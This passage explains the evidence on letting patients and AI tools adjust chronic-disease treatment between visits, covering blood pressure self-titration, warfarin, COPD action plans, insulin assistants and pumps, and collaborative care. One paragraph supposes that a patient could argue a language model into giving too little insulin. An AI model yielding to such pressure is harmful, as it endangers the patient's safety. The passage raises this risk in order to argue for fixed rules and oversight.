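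Asking a chatbot how sure it is seems the weakest of these suggestions. Elwyn warns that AI sounds just as confident when it is wrong, so it may also say it is sure when it is wrong. Asking it for options is much better, because the doctor and patient can use its answer in option talk and the doctor can add to it.

But all of this takes confidence, and patients with low activation are the least likely to question a doctor or rewrite a prompt. Developers can design the tool to do some of this work for them. If the bus driver types "What's the best drug for my diabetes?", the tool could reply with the main options and ask whether low blood sugar would be especially dangerous in her job. It could then offer her the three questions to take to the appointment.

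## Agreeing in advance who changes the treatment, and when

After the bus driver and her doctor choose a drug, its dose will often need changing before her next appointment. She can wait, or she can change the dose herself by rules they agreed on beforehand. Doctors call the second option self-titration. The doctor lets her adjust the dose but keeps authority over the rest of her treatment. Self-titration has worked well for high blood pressure. In chronic lung disease, however, researchers stopped one trial of self-management early because more patients were dying in the group with a plan.

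### Blood pressure: the TASMIN-SR trial

*Effect of self-monitoring and medication self-titration on systolic blood pressure* (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2014) reports TASMIN-SR, a British trial of 552 people from 59 general practices. Their average age was about 70, and all had raised blood pressure as well as diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease or a past stroke. Half had usual care, in which a general practitioner (GP) measured their blood pressure and adjusted their drugs at the GP's discretion. The other half learned to do both themselves at home.

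Training took two or three sessions of about an hour. According to the trial's protocol, *Targets and self-management for the control of blood pressure* (O'Brien, Bray and colleagues, 2013), patients practised measuring their blood pressure for a week before they learned how to change their drugs. Anyone who couldn't complete the training could keep measuring without changing their drugs. The researchers therefore checked whether each patient could do this particular task.

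Each trained patient then saw the GP to agree a plan with three steps. Each step was a single change, either a higher dose or an extra drug. The GP chose the drugs and could add blood tests. From then on the patient followed these rules:

- Measure blood pressure twice each morning, five minutes apart, for the first week of every month, and count only the second reading.
- Treat a reading above 120/75 as high. (The first number is the systolic pressure, as the heart beats, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats. The target at the clinic was 130/80, because blood pressure tends to be lower at home.)
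- After four or more high readings in the measuring week, two months running, take the next step and post a form to the GP. No appointment is necessary.
- If a reading is above 180/100, or its systolic number is below 100, measure a third time five minutes later. If the result is still that extreme, call the practice.
- After using all three steps, go back to the GP for a new plan.

Suppose the bus driver has high blood pressure as well as diabetes, and takes 5 mg of ramipril, a common blood pressure drug. Her first step is to double the ramipril and have a blood test two weeks later. The second is to add another drug, amlodipine, and the third is to double it. These are her readings for the first four months.

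| Month | Second reading on each of seven mornings | High readings | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 128/79, 118/73, 131/80, 126/78, 117/72, 124/77, 129/80 | 5 | Waits for April |
| April | 119/74, 127/78, 116/72, 125/77, 118/73, 130/81, 117/74 | 3 | Nothing, and the count starts again |
| May | 126/78, 132/82, 118/74, 129/79, 124/77, 127/80, 119/73 | 5 | Waits for June |
| June | 125/78, 123/76, 117/73, 184/102, 118/72, 128/79, 126/77 | 5 | Doubles the ramipril and posts the form |

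The reading of 184/102 in June alarms her, but a third measurement gives 138/84, so she doesn't have to call. Her readings are high again in July and August, so she adds the amlodipine. In October she gets 97/60 and then 96/61. She must call the practice about these because her plan covers only increases, not which drug to cut, and because fainting at the wheel would be far worse than another month of slightly high readings.

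Requiring two high months makes her less likely to change treatment because of chance variation. If 30% of her readings are above target and each morning is independent of the others, she has about a 13% chance of four or more high readings in a week, and less than a 2% chance of two such weeks in a row. If 70% of her readings are high, the chance of two such weeks in a row is 76%. The rule also delays treatment changes, and she waited from March to June for her first one. That delay is acceptable because high blood pressure usually does its damage over years.

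After 12 months, average blood pressure had fallen from 143/81 to 128/74 mmHg in the self-management group and from 144/80 to 138/76 mmHg under usual care. Allowing for each group's starting level, systolic pressure was 9.2 mmHg lower with self-management (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 12.7). McManus and colleagues expected a difference of that size to prevent about 30% of strokes if it lasted.

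The average number of blood pressure drugs rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per patient in the self-management group, and from 1.6 to 1.7 under usual care. According to McManus and colleagues, the extra medication is enough to explain the difference in blood pressure. The plan therefore worked mainly by allowing doses to change when readings warranted it, without waiting for an appointment. However, GPs in the usual-care group had no set target, which may have widened the gap.

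Side effects were about equally common in both groups. Dizziness affected 24% of self-managing patients and 19% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One person died in each group. A year's data on 450 patients can't rule out rare harms.

Most patients did not want this responsibility, or their doctors thought it unsuitable for them. GPs removed 3,353 of 10,764 potential participants before the researchers sent any invitations. Of the 2,003 people who actively declined, 36% did not want to alter their own medication. In the first six months, 50 patients withdrew from the self-management group and 33 from usual care. McManus and colleagues estimate that self-titration might suit about 20% of such patients outside a trial.

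The others can still measure at home and leave the changes to a clinician. *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring*, a later trial with 1,182 patients, tested this arrangement and found lower blood pressure after a year than with clinic readings. A tool could offer both arrangements and let the patient switch between them.

### Blood thinners

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies between people and changes with diet, illness and other drugs. Doctors check the dose with a blood test called the INR. The risk of a clot rises when the INR is below 2, and the risk of serious bleeding rises when it is above 4.5. Patients can test a drop of blood at home with a portable meter. They then either call a clinic for the dose (self-monitoring) or work it out from a schedule agreed beforehand (self-management).

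The Cochrane review *Self-monitoring and self-management of oral anticoagulation* (Heneghan, Garcia-Alamino and colleagues, 2016) combined 28 randomised trials with 8,950 people. The table compares each arrangement with standard care, so a risk ratio of 0.5 means half the risk under standard care.

| Arrangement | Risk ratio for clots | Risk ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| Patient tests, clinic sets the dose | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.97) | 0.94 (0.78 to 1.15) |
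| Patient tests and sets the dose | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.84) |

Heneghan and colleagues pooled both arrangements and found that major bleeding was about as common as under standard care (risk ratio 0.95). If patients had prevented clots simply by taking too much warfarin, bleeding would have increased.

It is tempting to conclude that patients should set the dose themselves, since they did best when they did. But the two rows come from different trials with different patients, and the people who learn to manage warfarin alone are probably more capable and healthier than average. Within each trial, random assignment deals with that problem. Between trials it doesn't. The review supports a more modest conclusion, that selected and trained patients can safely adjust a drug that is dangerous in both directions. (Many patients now take newer blood thinners that don't need this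 kind of adjustment.)

### When a plan may have cost lives

Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways, have flare-ups in which their breathing gets worse over a few days. Early treatment with steroid tablets and antibiotics can shorten a flare-up, so many COPD plans let patients start these drugs themselves.

Fan and colleagues (2012), in *A comprehensive care management program to prevent chronic obstructive pulmonary disease hospitalizations*, tested such a plan in 20 outpatient clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had been in hospital with COPD in the past year. Those in the programme had four individual lessons, a group lesson, an action plan for flare-ups and regular phone calls from a care manager. The researchers intended to enrol 960 people, but the committee monitoring the data stopped the programme after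 426 had enrolled. By then, 28 of the 209 patients in the programme had died, compared with 10 of the 217 under usual care. The programme had not reduced hospital admissions for COPD either, with one-year figures of 27% in the programme and 24% under usual care.

Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. Linda Nici, a lung specialist, discusses several possibilities in a conference report by Ambrosino, Casaburi and colleagues (2015), *8th International conference on management and rehabilitation of chronic respiratory failure*. Patients were told to report flare-ups, but 600 flare-ups led to only 27 calls. Patients also started steroids or antibiotics late. This may explain why the programme didn't help, but not why more people died, because patients under usual care started just as late.

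Nici's other suggestions could explain a difference between the groups. Patients and staff may have relied on the care manager when a lung specialist should have seen the patient, or the training may have made patients overconfident, so that they put off getting help. Both are plausible, but the trial didn't measure either.

Effing (2023), in *Developments in respiratory self-management interventions over the last two decades*, suggests another cause may be that the action plans covered only COPD, when many people with severe COPD have other illnesses. Heart failure, for example, also causes breathlessness. A patient who mistakes it for a COPD flare-up and takes steroids could go days without the right treatment while her heart gets worse.

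Chance may also have exaggerated the harm, since trials that stop early because of a large difference tend to overstate it. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk of death ran from about 1.5 to 6 times the risk under usual care, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the harm.

An earlier trial makes the result harder to understand. In 2010, Rice and colleagues gave similar veterans a simpler programme: a written plan, prescriptions for both drugs and a care manager they could contact. Hospital admissions and emergency visits for COPD fell by 41%. More teaching and phone calls evidently don't make a plan safer by themselves.

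Later trials have been mostly reassuring. In *Exacerbation action plans for patients with COPD and comorbidities*, Lenferink, van der Palen and colleagues (2019) tested plans that also covered patients' heart disease, diabetes, anxiety or depression. The plans didn't significantly reduce the number of days with a flare-up, but flare-ups were shorter, and patients were 45% less likely to go into hospital with a breathing problem. Four of 102 patients with these plans died, compared with seven of 99 under usual care. These numbers are too small to show that the plans saved lives, or that covering other illnesses is what makes a plan safe.

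The Cochrane review *Self-management interventions for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2022) pooled 27 studies with 6,008 people and found somewhat fewer admissions for breathing problems and no excess deaths, but rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. Individual programmes may still be unsafe, even if the average result is good. NEJM Journal Watch describes a COPD trial whose researchers first reported in 2018 that self-management reduced admissions and emergency visits. A year later they found that a programming error had reversed the result. Patients in the self-management group had 1.4 such events in six months, compared with 0.7 under usual care.

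Delegation is harder for COPD than for high blood pressure. The bus driver reads a number from a machine while she feels well and has two months to act on it. A COPD patient has to judge her own symptoms while she is ill and short of breath, when a delay of a few days may matter and the symptoms may have another cause. Nici cites an analysis in which only about 40% of patients managed their flare-ups successfully. Schrijver, Effing and colleagues report in *Does adherence to exacerbation action plans matter?* that patients who follow their plans have shorter flare-ups, though these patients may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

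### What a safe plan contains

TASMIN-SR and the COPD trials together suggest five parts that a plan needs before a patient or an AI tool acts on it.

| Part | TASMIN-SR's version | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Four high readings in a week, two months running | The patient has to decide, while unwell, whether she is ill enough to act |
| Limited action | One drug change, chosen beforehand | A single mistake does serious harm |
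| Stop rule | Call the practice about very high or very low readings | She keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Named person who is told | The GP gets a form after each change | Patient and clinic each assume the other has noticed |
| Expiry date | A new plan after three steps | Old instructions outlast the reasons for them |

COPD plans can't always have a trigger as clear as a blood pressure reading, so they need stricter rules for when the patient should stop relying on the plan and call. A patient might start steroids when two listed symptoms get worse for two days, but call the same day if she also has chest pain or swollen ankles, or if she feels no better after 48 hours. Lenferink's plans, which cover several diseases, are a better model for this than a plan for COPD alone. The bus driver needs a similar rule for days when she is vomiting, because dehydration combined with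 some blood pressure drugs can damage the kidneys.

The 27 calls for 600 flare-ups show the risk of relying on a sick person to report. A tool can automatically message the named person whenever the patient takes a step. It can also report when the patient sends nothing, as in a measuring week with no readings.

The main weakness of TASMIN-SR was that its treatment plans had no expiry date of their own. A patient whose readings stayed good would never use up her three steps, so her plan would last until the trial ended. By the time McManus and colleagues published their results, recommended targets for most of these conditions had moved back towards 140/90, and a patient still following her old plan would have kept adding drugs to reach 120/75 at home. A plan should therefore expire on a set date, perhaps after a year, or sooner if the patient goes into hospital, becomes pregnant or starts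 a drug that interacts with those in the plan.

### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin

Software can follow the same kind of plan. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues tested a voice assistant for people with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust basal insulin, a long-acting injection taken once a day (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, 2023). Finding the right dose takes many small changes, but clinics often make them only at visits three to six months apart.

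Each patient's clinician chose a starting insulin dose, a target range for blood sugar before breakfast and instructions for changing the dose, and could set a maximum dose. Patients spoke to a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day. They reported their latest blood sugar reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the assistant told them their next dose. It also had emergency instructions for very high and very low blood sugar. Clinicians could watch the data on a website and change the limits, which they did for four of the 16 patients who used the assistant.

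The other 16 patients had usual care and kept an online log. The results after eight weeks were:

| Result | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Patients who reached the blood sugar goal | 81% | 25% |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

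The assistant handled all 11 low episodes by reducing the dose, and neither group had a severe one. But with only 32 people, the trial would probably have missed a serious harm that affected one patient in 50.

As in TASMIN-SR, the patients who did better had more dose changes. A nurse who phoned every morning with the same instructions might have done as well, and the trial had no such group. The trial is therefore better evidence for frequent adjustment than for AI. But the software can make these calls to thousands of people every day.

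The trial included most of the plan's five parts. The trigger was a blood sugar reading, the clinician limited the action, and emergency instructions covered extreme readings. Clinicians could see every change on a website, but only if they checked it. The end of the eight-week trial was in effect the expiry date, and a clinic that adopted such an assistant would have to set an expiry date of its own.

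Later systems have been larger and more elaborate. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomised trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. Blood sugar control was no worse with the AI system than with senior specialists, and adverse events did not increase. This was a harder test than Nayak's because the system was compared with experts.

More personalized advice does not always produce better results. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a trial of a calculator for people with type 1 diabetes that learned from their earlier meals. Patients accepted 79% of its suggested doses, compared with 94% from an ordinary calculator, and their blood sugar was no better. They may have trusted it less because they couldn't predict it. Patients could override the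 suggested doses and sometimes did, so a developer who tests only the quality of the suggestions will overestimate the benefit.

Software may also add little when a paper plan already works. Boer, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *A Smart Mobile Health Tool Versus a Paper Action Plan*, gave 43 Dutch COPD patients an app that combined their symptoms with measurements of breathing, oxygen and temperature, and then advised them without involving a clinician. Another 44 used a paper plan. Over a year, the app group averaged 30.6 weeks without a flare-up, compared with 28.0 for the paper group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The app could suggest more inhaler use, breathing techniques or a call to the clinic, while the paper plan also let some patients start steroids or antibiotics. Half the patients whose app use was recorded opened it seven times or fewer.

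### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

With Nayak's assistant, the patient still injected each dose and could decline it. Automated insulin delivery removes that step, because the pump changes the dose itself. Yogish Kudva and colleagues published a randomised trial of such a system in 2025, in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points in the group using the system and by 0.3 points in the control group.

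Nobody could ask the wearer's permission for nearly 300 adjustments a day. Designers have instead divided the settings among the people involved and the device. The details vary, but a typical division is:

| Setting or action | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Range of permitted glucose targets, and how the algorithm calculates a dose | Manufacturer, with a regulator's clearance |
| Target within that range | Clinician and wearer |
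| Amount of insulin for a given amount of carbohydrate | Clinician at first, then adjusted with the wearer |
| Telling the pump about a meal | Wearer |
| Exercise setting, pausing insulin, switching automation off | Wearer |
| Background insulin from minute to minute | Algorithm |

The manufacturer of an automated insulin pump has more power over treatment than it would with a paper plan. In TASMIN-SR, the GP could write any sensible step into the plan, but a clinician who wants a glucose target below the lowest one on a pump's menu can't have it while the automation is on. Some pumps restrict clinicians further. The iLet, for example, starts from the wearer's body weight, works out the rest itself, and doesn't let clinicians set the background insulin rate. The wearer describes a meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller instead of counting carbohydrates. This design saves work and suits people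 who find the arithmetic hard, but it gives experienced wearers and their specialists fewer ways to correct the device.

These pumps also have an automatic stop rule. If the sensor signal is lost for long enough, the pump stops adjusting insulin to sensor readings, switches to a simpler way of delivering it and alerts the wearer. An AI tool that advises on blood pressure could similarly withhold new dose advice when readings stop arriving, instead of basing it on old ones.

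If the bus driver eventually needs insulin, a pump could spare her dozens of small decisions during a shift. She would still have to enter her lunch and choose the exercise setting before a long walk. She and her clinician would also have to agree on a glucose target high enough to keep her safe while driving.

### When a language model makes the adjustment

Nayak's assistant used AI to hold the conversation, while a fixed rule calculated the dose. A simple rule of this kind might add two units when three morning readings average above 130 mg/dL, and cut the dose by a tenth after any reading below 70. A clinician can work out in advance how the rule will change the dose for any set of readings.

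A language model could consider much more than the simple rule does. Suppose the bus driver is on insulin and says she has had a stomach bug since Tuesday, has hardly eaten and starts work at five tomorrow. Her morning readings have been high, so the simple rule adds two units. A good clinician would probably hold the dose or lower it and ask more questions, and a capable model might do the same. On average, the model's decisions could well be better than the rule's.

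But a clinician who signs a rule knows what it contains, whereas with a model she can only approve limits on what it may do and review evidence of how it has behaved so far. The model may give a different dose when the same facts are worded differently. A patient who fears gaining weight might also get the model to give her too little insulin by arguing with it, which is impossible with a fixed formula.

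Testing gives limited assurance. If a model gives no dangerous dose in 3,000 test conversations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. If 10,000 patients each ask once a day, the model could still give ten dangerous doses daily. Real patients may also say things the testers never thought of.

The safest arrangement at present is for the model to work within a plan it can't change. The model talks to the patient, collects her readings and repeats them back to her, because mistaking 15 for 50 could lead to the wrong dose even with a perfect rule. A fixed rule determines the proposed dose. The model may suggest holding or lowering it when she mentions something the rule doesn't account for, but it can't go above the rule's dose, and separate software blocks any dose outside the clinician's limits. Too little insulin is also dangerous, so the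 model's reductions need a limit, such as one day before a clinician has to decide.

This gives up some of the benefit, because a model that can only be more cautious than the rule will never raise a dose faster for a patient who needs it. Developers could widen the model's authority in stages by recording what it would have advised and comparing that with the rule, clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. Utah's prescription pilot has not gone this far, since its chatbot may renew a drug but not change the treatment.

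Approval of a language model should also apply only to a particular version and lapse when the supplier changes it. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and the new version may give different advice to the same patient, whereas a printed rule stays the same until someone rewrites it. Until the clinic has tested the new version, the tool can go back to the fixed rule, so the bus driver can still get her dose in the morning.

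## Following up between visits

A patient with an agreed dosing plan knows what to do when her readings are high. The plan doesn't help if she stops taking readings, or if she follows every step and gets no better. Someone has to notice these problems, and in collaborative care that is the care manager's job. Most trials of collaborative care have been in depression, which is common among people with diabetes and makes it harder to keep up with tablets, meals and exercise.

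### Collaborative care week by week

Suppose the bus driver tells her doctor that she sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her friends. She fills in the PHQ-9, a set of nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. She scores 16, which indicates moderately severe depression. She and the doctor choose an antidepressant, and a care manager adds her to a list of everyone at the clinic under treatment for depression. The list shows each patient's first score, latest score and date of last contact, so the care manager can see who is overdue for a call and who isn't improving.

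Her first five months might go like this.

| Week | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | The care manager explains that the drug takes weeks to work and arranges the first call |
| 2 | 16 | She says the tablets make her sick on early shifts and she has been skipping them; she agrees to take them with dinner |
| 4 | 14 | She now takes them every day, so they wait |
| 8 | 13 | Her score is still far from half its starting level, so the care manager takes her case to the weekly review with a psychiatrist, who suggests a higher dose or a short course of talking therapy; she and her doctor choose the therapy |
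| 12 | 9 | She is improving, and the psychiatrist advises no further change |
| 20 | 4 | She and the care manager write down her early warning signs and what to do about them, and the calls become monthly |

The psychiatrist usually doesn't meet the patient. In an hour, a psychiatrist and a care manager can discuss several patients who aren't improving, so a scarce specialist can help many more people than through appointments. The patient's own doctor still prescribes, and she has to agree to each change.

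The review in week eight happens because her score had not met a target by a set date. In ordinary care, she would have had to make an appointment and say that the treatment wasn't working, which is hard for someone who is depressed and may think the failure is her own fault. Without the call in week two, the doctor might have concluded two months later that the drug had failed, when the patient had hardly taken it.

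### IMPACT and later trials

The best-known test of collaborative care is IMPACT, an American trial of 1,801 people with depression, aged 60 or over, at 18 primary care clinics. Half had access for up to a year to a care manager supervised by a psychiatrist and a primary care expert. The care manager supported treatment with antidepressants or gave a brief therapy that teaches people to solve everyday problems. The others had usual care. After 12 months, symptoms had fallen by at least half in 45% of the collaborative care group, compared with 19% of the usual care group.

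That is about one extra patient for every four in the programme, though more than half of the patients with a care manager didn't reach that mark. The interviewers who measured depression didn't know which group each patient was in, according to *A collaborative care management programme in a primary care setting was effective*, a summary of the trial. Hunkeler, Katon and colleagues followed the patients for another year after the programme ended and found that the collaborative care group was still less depressed (*Long term outcomes from the IMPACT randomised trial for depressed elderly patients*).

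IMPACT did better than most. A 2012 Cochrane review of 79 randomised trials found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.36), according to *Clinical effectiveness of collaborative care for depression in UK primary care (CADET)*. CADET, a British trial, found a benefit of 0.26. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of five or six points, 0.29 is about a point and a half. A random patient given collaborative care would be less depressed than a random patient from the comparison group about 58% of the time. The benefit was similar in American and British trials, so it doesn't depend on one country's health system.

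Collaborative care can also extend to diabetes. In 2010 Wayne Katon and colleagues published a trial of 214 people with depression and poorly controlled diabetes, heart disease or both. Nurses tracked blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol along with mood, and when a number stayed high, treatment changed on a doctor's advice. After a year, HbA1c was about 0.6 percentage points lower than under usual care, and depression was milder. Katon's nurses kept following up until the results changed, whereas the decision aids that had no clear effect on blood sugar were meant to improve a single conversation.

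### Which parts matter

A developer who wants to automate collaborative care needs to know which parts of it produce the benefit. Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*, obtained the individual records of 20,046 patients from 35 trials. They noted which of 20 features each programme had and statistically grouped features that tended to occur together. They then estimated how much depression fell when a programme had more of the features in each group.

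| Group of features | Examples | Change in depression for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic treatment | Psychotherapy that follows a manual, involving family or friends, coping strategies | −0.07 |
| Measurement-based care | Contact at least every two weeks, a shared medical record | −0.04 |
| Patient-centred care | Attention to preferences, setting goals, regular case reviews | −0.04 |
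| Integrated mental healthcare | A care manager with a mental health background, a plan to prevent relapse | −0.04 |

Schillok and colleagues conclude that therapy and family involvement deserve priority. An earlier analysis, *Characteristics of Effective Collaborative Care for Treatment of Depression*, also found better results in programmes that included psychological treatment. This would be inconvenient for developers, because therapy and family involvement are harder to automate than the measurements.

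But the ranking is less certain than it looks. Chance could easily produce the gap of 0.03 between the top group and the others, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, which gives the gap a standard error of nearly 0.03 if the estimates are roughly independent. The trials also randomised patients to whole programmes, so a programme with therapy may have differed from one without it in other ways, such as money or enthusiasm. Schillok and colleagues chose the four groups after their original five overlapped too much to separate, and they describe that analysis as exploratory. Their overall effect was 0.20, smaller than in the Cochrane review, even though the trials that shared their data had more intensive programmes than those that didn't.

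The finding about how care managers contact patients is more useful for designers. *Impact of telephone delivered case-management on the effectiveness of collaborative care* compared trials in which care managers phoned patients with trials in which they met them, and found almost no difference in depression. A good care manager evidently doesn't need to see patients in person, but the analysis doesn't show whether the caller has to be human.

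### Two programmes that changed little

British researchers have tested other ways to improve care for long-term conditions, with disappointing results. In WISE, a large trial, general practices learned to support self-management in people with diabetes, lung disease or irritable bowel syndrome. Staff attended two three-hour sessions and received guidebooks for patients, a directory of local services and a form for patients to note what they needed help with. A year later, patients in the trained practices were no better off than those in the other practices.

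*Implementation of a self-management support approach (WISE) across a health system* (Kennedy, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) looked into why. Staff engaged with the training but used the tools inconsistently, and they hardly used the form for patients' needs. Practices gave priority to the clinical targets that a national scheme paid them to meet. The 24 patients interviewed had noticed no change. Most patients probably never got the support, so WISE is weak evidence on whether supporting self-management works.

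The 3D trial, reported in *Management of multimorbidity using a patient-centred care model* (Salisbury, Man and colleagues, 2018), studied 1,546 people with at least three kinds of long-term condition in 33 practices. The intervention practices changed their care by offering one full review every six months instead of separate check-ups for each disease. A nurse asked what bothered the patient most, a pharmacist checked their drugs, and a named doctor agreed a written plan with them. Practices received £30 for each completed review.

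Patients in those practices reported a better experience of patient-centred care. Their quality of life was the same as in the other practices, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale where 1 is full health (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02). This narrow interval makes a noticeable improvement in quality of life very unlikely.

IMPACT followed patients up sooner than 3D did. The bus driver's care manager spoke to her after two weeks, while a 3D patient who stopped her tablets after two weeks could have waited more than five months for her next review. 3D also had no equivalent of the PHQ-9. No single score shows that the plan is failing for someone with arthritis, diabetes and heart disease, so nothing required anyone to change it. Still, quality of life in people with several diseases is harder to improve than depression, and 3D might have failed even with fortnightly calls.

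### Heart failure: readings with and without a response

Heart failure is a clearer comparison because its warning signs can be measured. A failing heart lets fluid build up, and a patient may gain a couple of kilograms in the days before she becomes breathless enough to need hospital care. If she weighs herself every morning and sends in the reading, a clinician could raise her dose of water tablets in time. Sarwat Chaudhry and colleagues tested this idea in the American trial Tele-HF, published in 2010, and Friedrich Koehler and colleagues tested it in the German trial TIM-HF2, published in 2018.

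| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653, recently in hospital for heart failure | 1,571, in hospital for heart failure within the past year |
| What they sent each day | Answers about symptoms and weight, to an automated phone line | Weight, blood pressure, heart tracing, oxygen level and how they felt |
| Who responded | Staff at the patient's clinic, on weekdays | Doctors and nurses at one centre, day and night |
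| Use | 14% never called; 55% still called three times a week at the end | 97% sent at least 70% of their daily readings |
| Main result | 52.3% died or returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 51.5% under usual care | Patients lost 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned heart-related hospital stays, compared with 24.2 under usual care |

In TIM-HF2, deaths were also about 30% less frequent with monitoring. This may be because staff could phone a patient at night, change her drugs or send her to hospital. In Tele-HF, by contrast, staff might not respond to a worrying answer from Friday evening until Monday.

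But a staffed response is not enough to guarantee a benefit. Koehler's group found no reduction in deaths in an earlier trial of 710 patients, which also had doctors on duty around the clock. In BEAT-HF, an American trial of 1,437 patients published in 2016, nurses made coaching calls and followed up abnormal readings, but about half the patients in each group were back in hospital within six months. Koehler's group also chose patients more carefully for TIM-HF2 than for the earlier trial. They took only people with a recent hospital stay, who had more to gain, and excluded those with significant depression.

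The trials support the weaker claim that collecting readings does nothing by itself. Anyone buying a monitoring tool should therefore ask who will see a bad reading, how soon, and whether that person can change the treatment. Someone also has to keep patients sending readings. In Tele-HF, a patient who stopped calling was probably more likely to be in trouble than one who phoned daily, so care managers should follow up when readings stop as well as when they are high.

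### What a staffed response costs

Suppose a clinic monitors 1,000 patients, each patient sets off two alerts a month, and a nurse needs six minutes to open the record, make a call and write a note:

1,000 × 2 × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours a month

That is more than one full-time job, not counting the nurse's calls to patients who didn't set off an alert. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes at least four full-time staff, even if no alerts come in, because a week has 168 hours.

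A clinic can reduce the 200 hours by setting the alarm limits wider, but then it catches fewer real problems. It can also have an AI tool sort the alerts. If the tool could close 70% of them after an exchange with the patient, and the remaining 600 took eight minutes each because they were harder, staff time would fall to 80 hours. The clinic would then need to know how often the tool closes a serious alert. If one alert in 100 is serious, there are 20 a month, and a tool that wrongly closes 5% of those misses one patient every month. Accuracy across all 2,000 alerts is a poor measure of this, because a tool that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

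### Which of the care manager's tasks AI can take on

A care manager's job consists of several tasks, and they differ in how much of each software can do.

| Task | What AI can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the list | Update it and flag patients who have gone quiet | Deciding who joins and who leaves |
| Collecting scores | Ask by text or voice, at any hour and in many languages | Finding out why an answer doesn't fit the rest |
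| Calling patients | Make routine check-ins and coach on habits | Persuading someone who has stopped answering, or helping with a crisis at home |
| Preparing the case review | Summarise the record and suggest options | Checking the summary against what the patient reports |
| Changing treatment | Apply a dosing rule agreed beforehand | Any change outside the rule |

AI can also set how much of a clinician's time each patient gets. John Piette and colleagues tested this in a trial, published in 2022, of 278 patients with chronic back pain in the US veterans' health system. All were offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change thoughts and habits that make pain harder to live with. In the standard group, a therapist phoned for 45 minutes every week. In the other group, patients reported their step counts and how much pain had interfered with their day.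 The software used these reports to recommend a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or an automated message for the next week, and it learned from how patients responded.

After three months, the AI group was doing at least as well as the standard group, with less than half the therapist time. After six months, 37% of the AI group had a meaningful improvement in everyday functioning, compared with 19% of the standard group. The trial's main test was whether the AI group did no worse at three months, so the six-month advantage needs confirming and is less certain than the reduction in therapist time. With this method, the bus driver would get a long call in the week she skips her tablets and a text message in the weeks when all is well.

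In Piette's trial, a therapist still delivered the therapy, but Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues tested an app with no human coach in a trial published in JAMA in 2025. The participants were 368 overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. Half were referred to the app, which sent personalised prompts about diet and exercise and came with a digital scale, and half to a remote programme with human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met a target based on weight, activity and HbA1c.

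More people started the app programme than the coaching programme (93% compared with 83%), and more completed it (64% compared with 50%), perhaps because an app doesn't have a timetable. On average, a coach was no better than the app at helping people change their habits, but the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have met the target without help. Nobody in the trial depended on the app to adjust a drug or spot a dangerous symptom, so the result applies only to the coaching part of a care manager's job.

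In 2025 Anil Palepu and colleagues at Google extended AMIE, the system in the Boston clinic study, from diagnosis to managing a disease over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient, while another uses clinical guidelines and drug information to plan tests and treatment. They tested it on 100 invented cases with three visits each, in which actors played the patients by text chat. For comparison, 21 primary care doctors handled the same cases. Specialists who didn't know who had produced each plan rated AMIE's plans at least as highly overall as the doctors' plans, and found its treatments more precise and closer to guidelines.

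Real patients may lose a job between visits or say they are taking tablets when they aren't, but the patients in this study were actors following scripts. The study is therefore weak evidence that AMIE can get the facts from a patient over a year, though it is good evidence that AMIE can plan the next step when it knows them.

A second Google study from 2025 tested how a physician might supervise such a system. Elahe Vedadi and colleagues stopped AMIE from giving patients individual medical advice. It took the history, then drafted a summary, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor could edit all of these before approving them. In 60 acted cases, AMIE's drafts led to better decisions than drafts by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. These clinicians weren't used to withholding advice, which probably put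 them at a disadvantage.

This arrangement resembles the weekly case review, where a psychiatrist advises on patients whom only the care manager has spoken to. In both, as in Utah's prescription pilot, the reviewer depends on information they didn't gather themselves. A psychiatrist who doubts a care manager's account can ask how the patient sounded on the phone. A doctor who reviews AMIE's drafts should at least have the transcript, and should speak to some patients, including some whose summaries look unremarkable.

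### An assistant that serves only one party

Care managers talk to the patient, the doctor and the specialist, so they often know when these people have different ideas about the plan. Most AI assistants serve only one user. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026), in *Rethinking Health Agents*, argue that this fragments care, because patients, families and clinicians each get advice that the others can't see.

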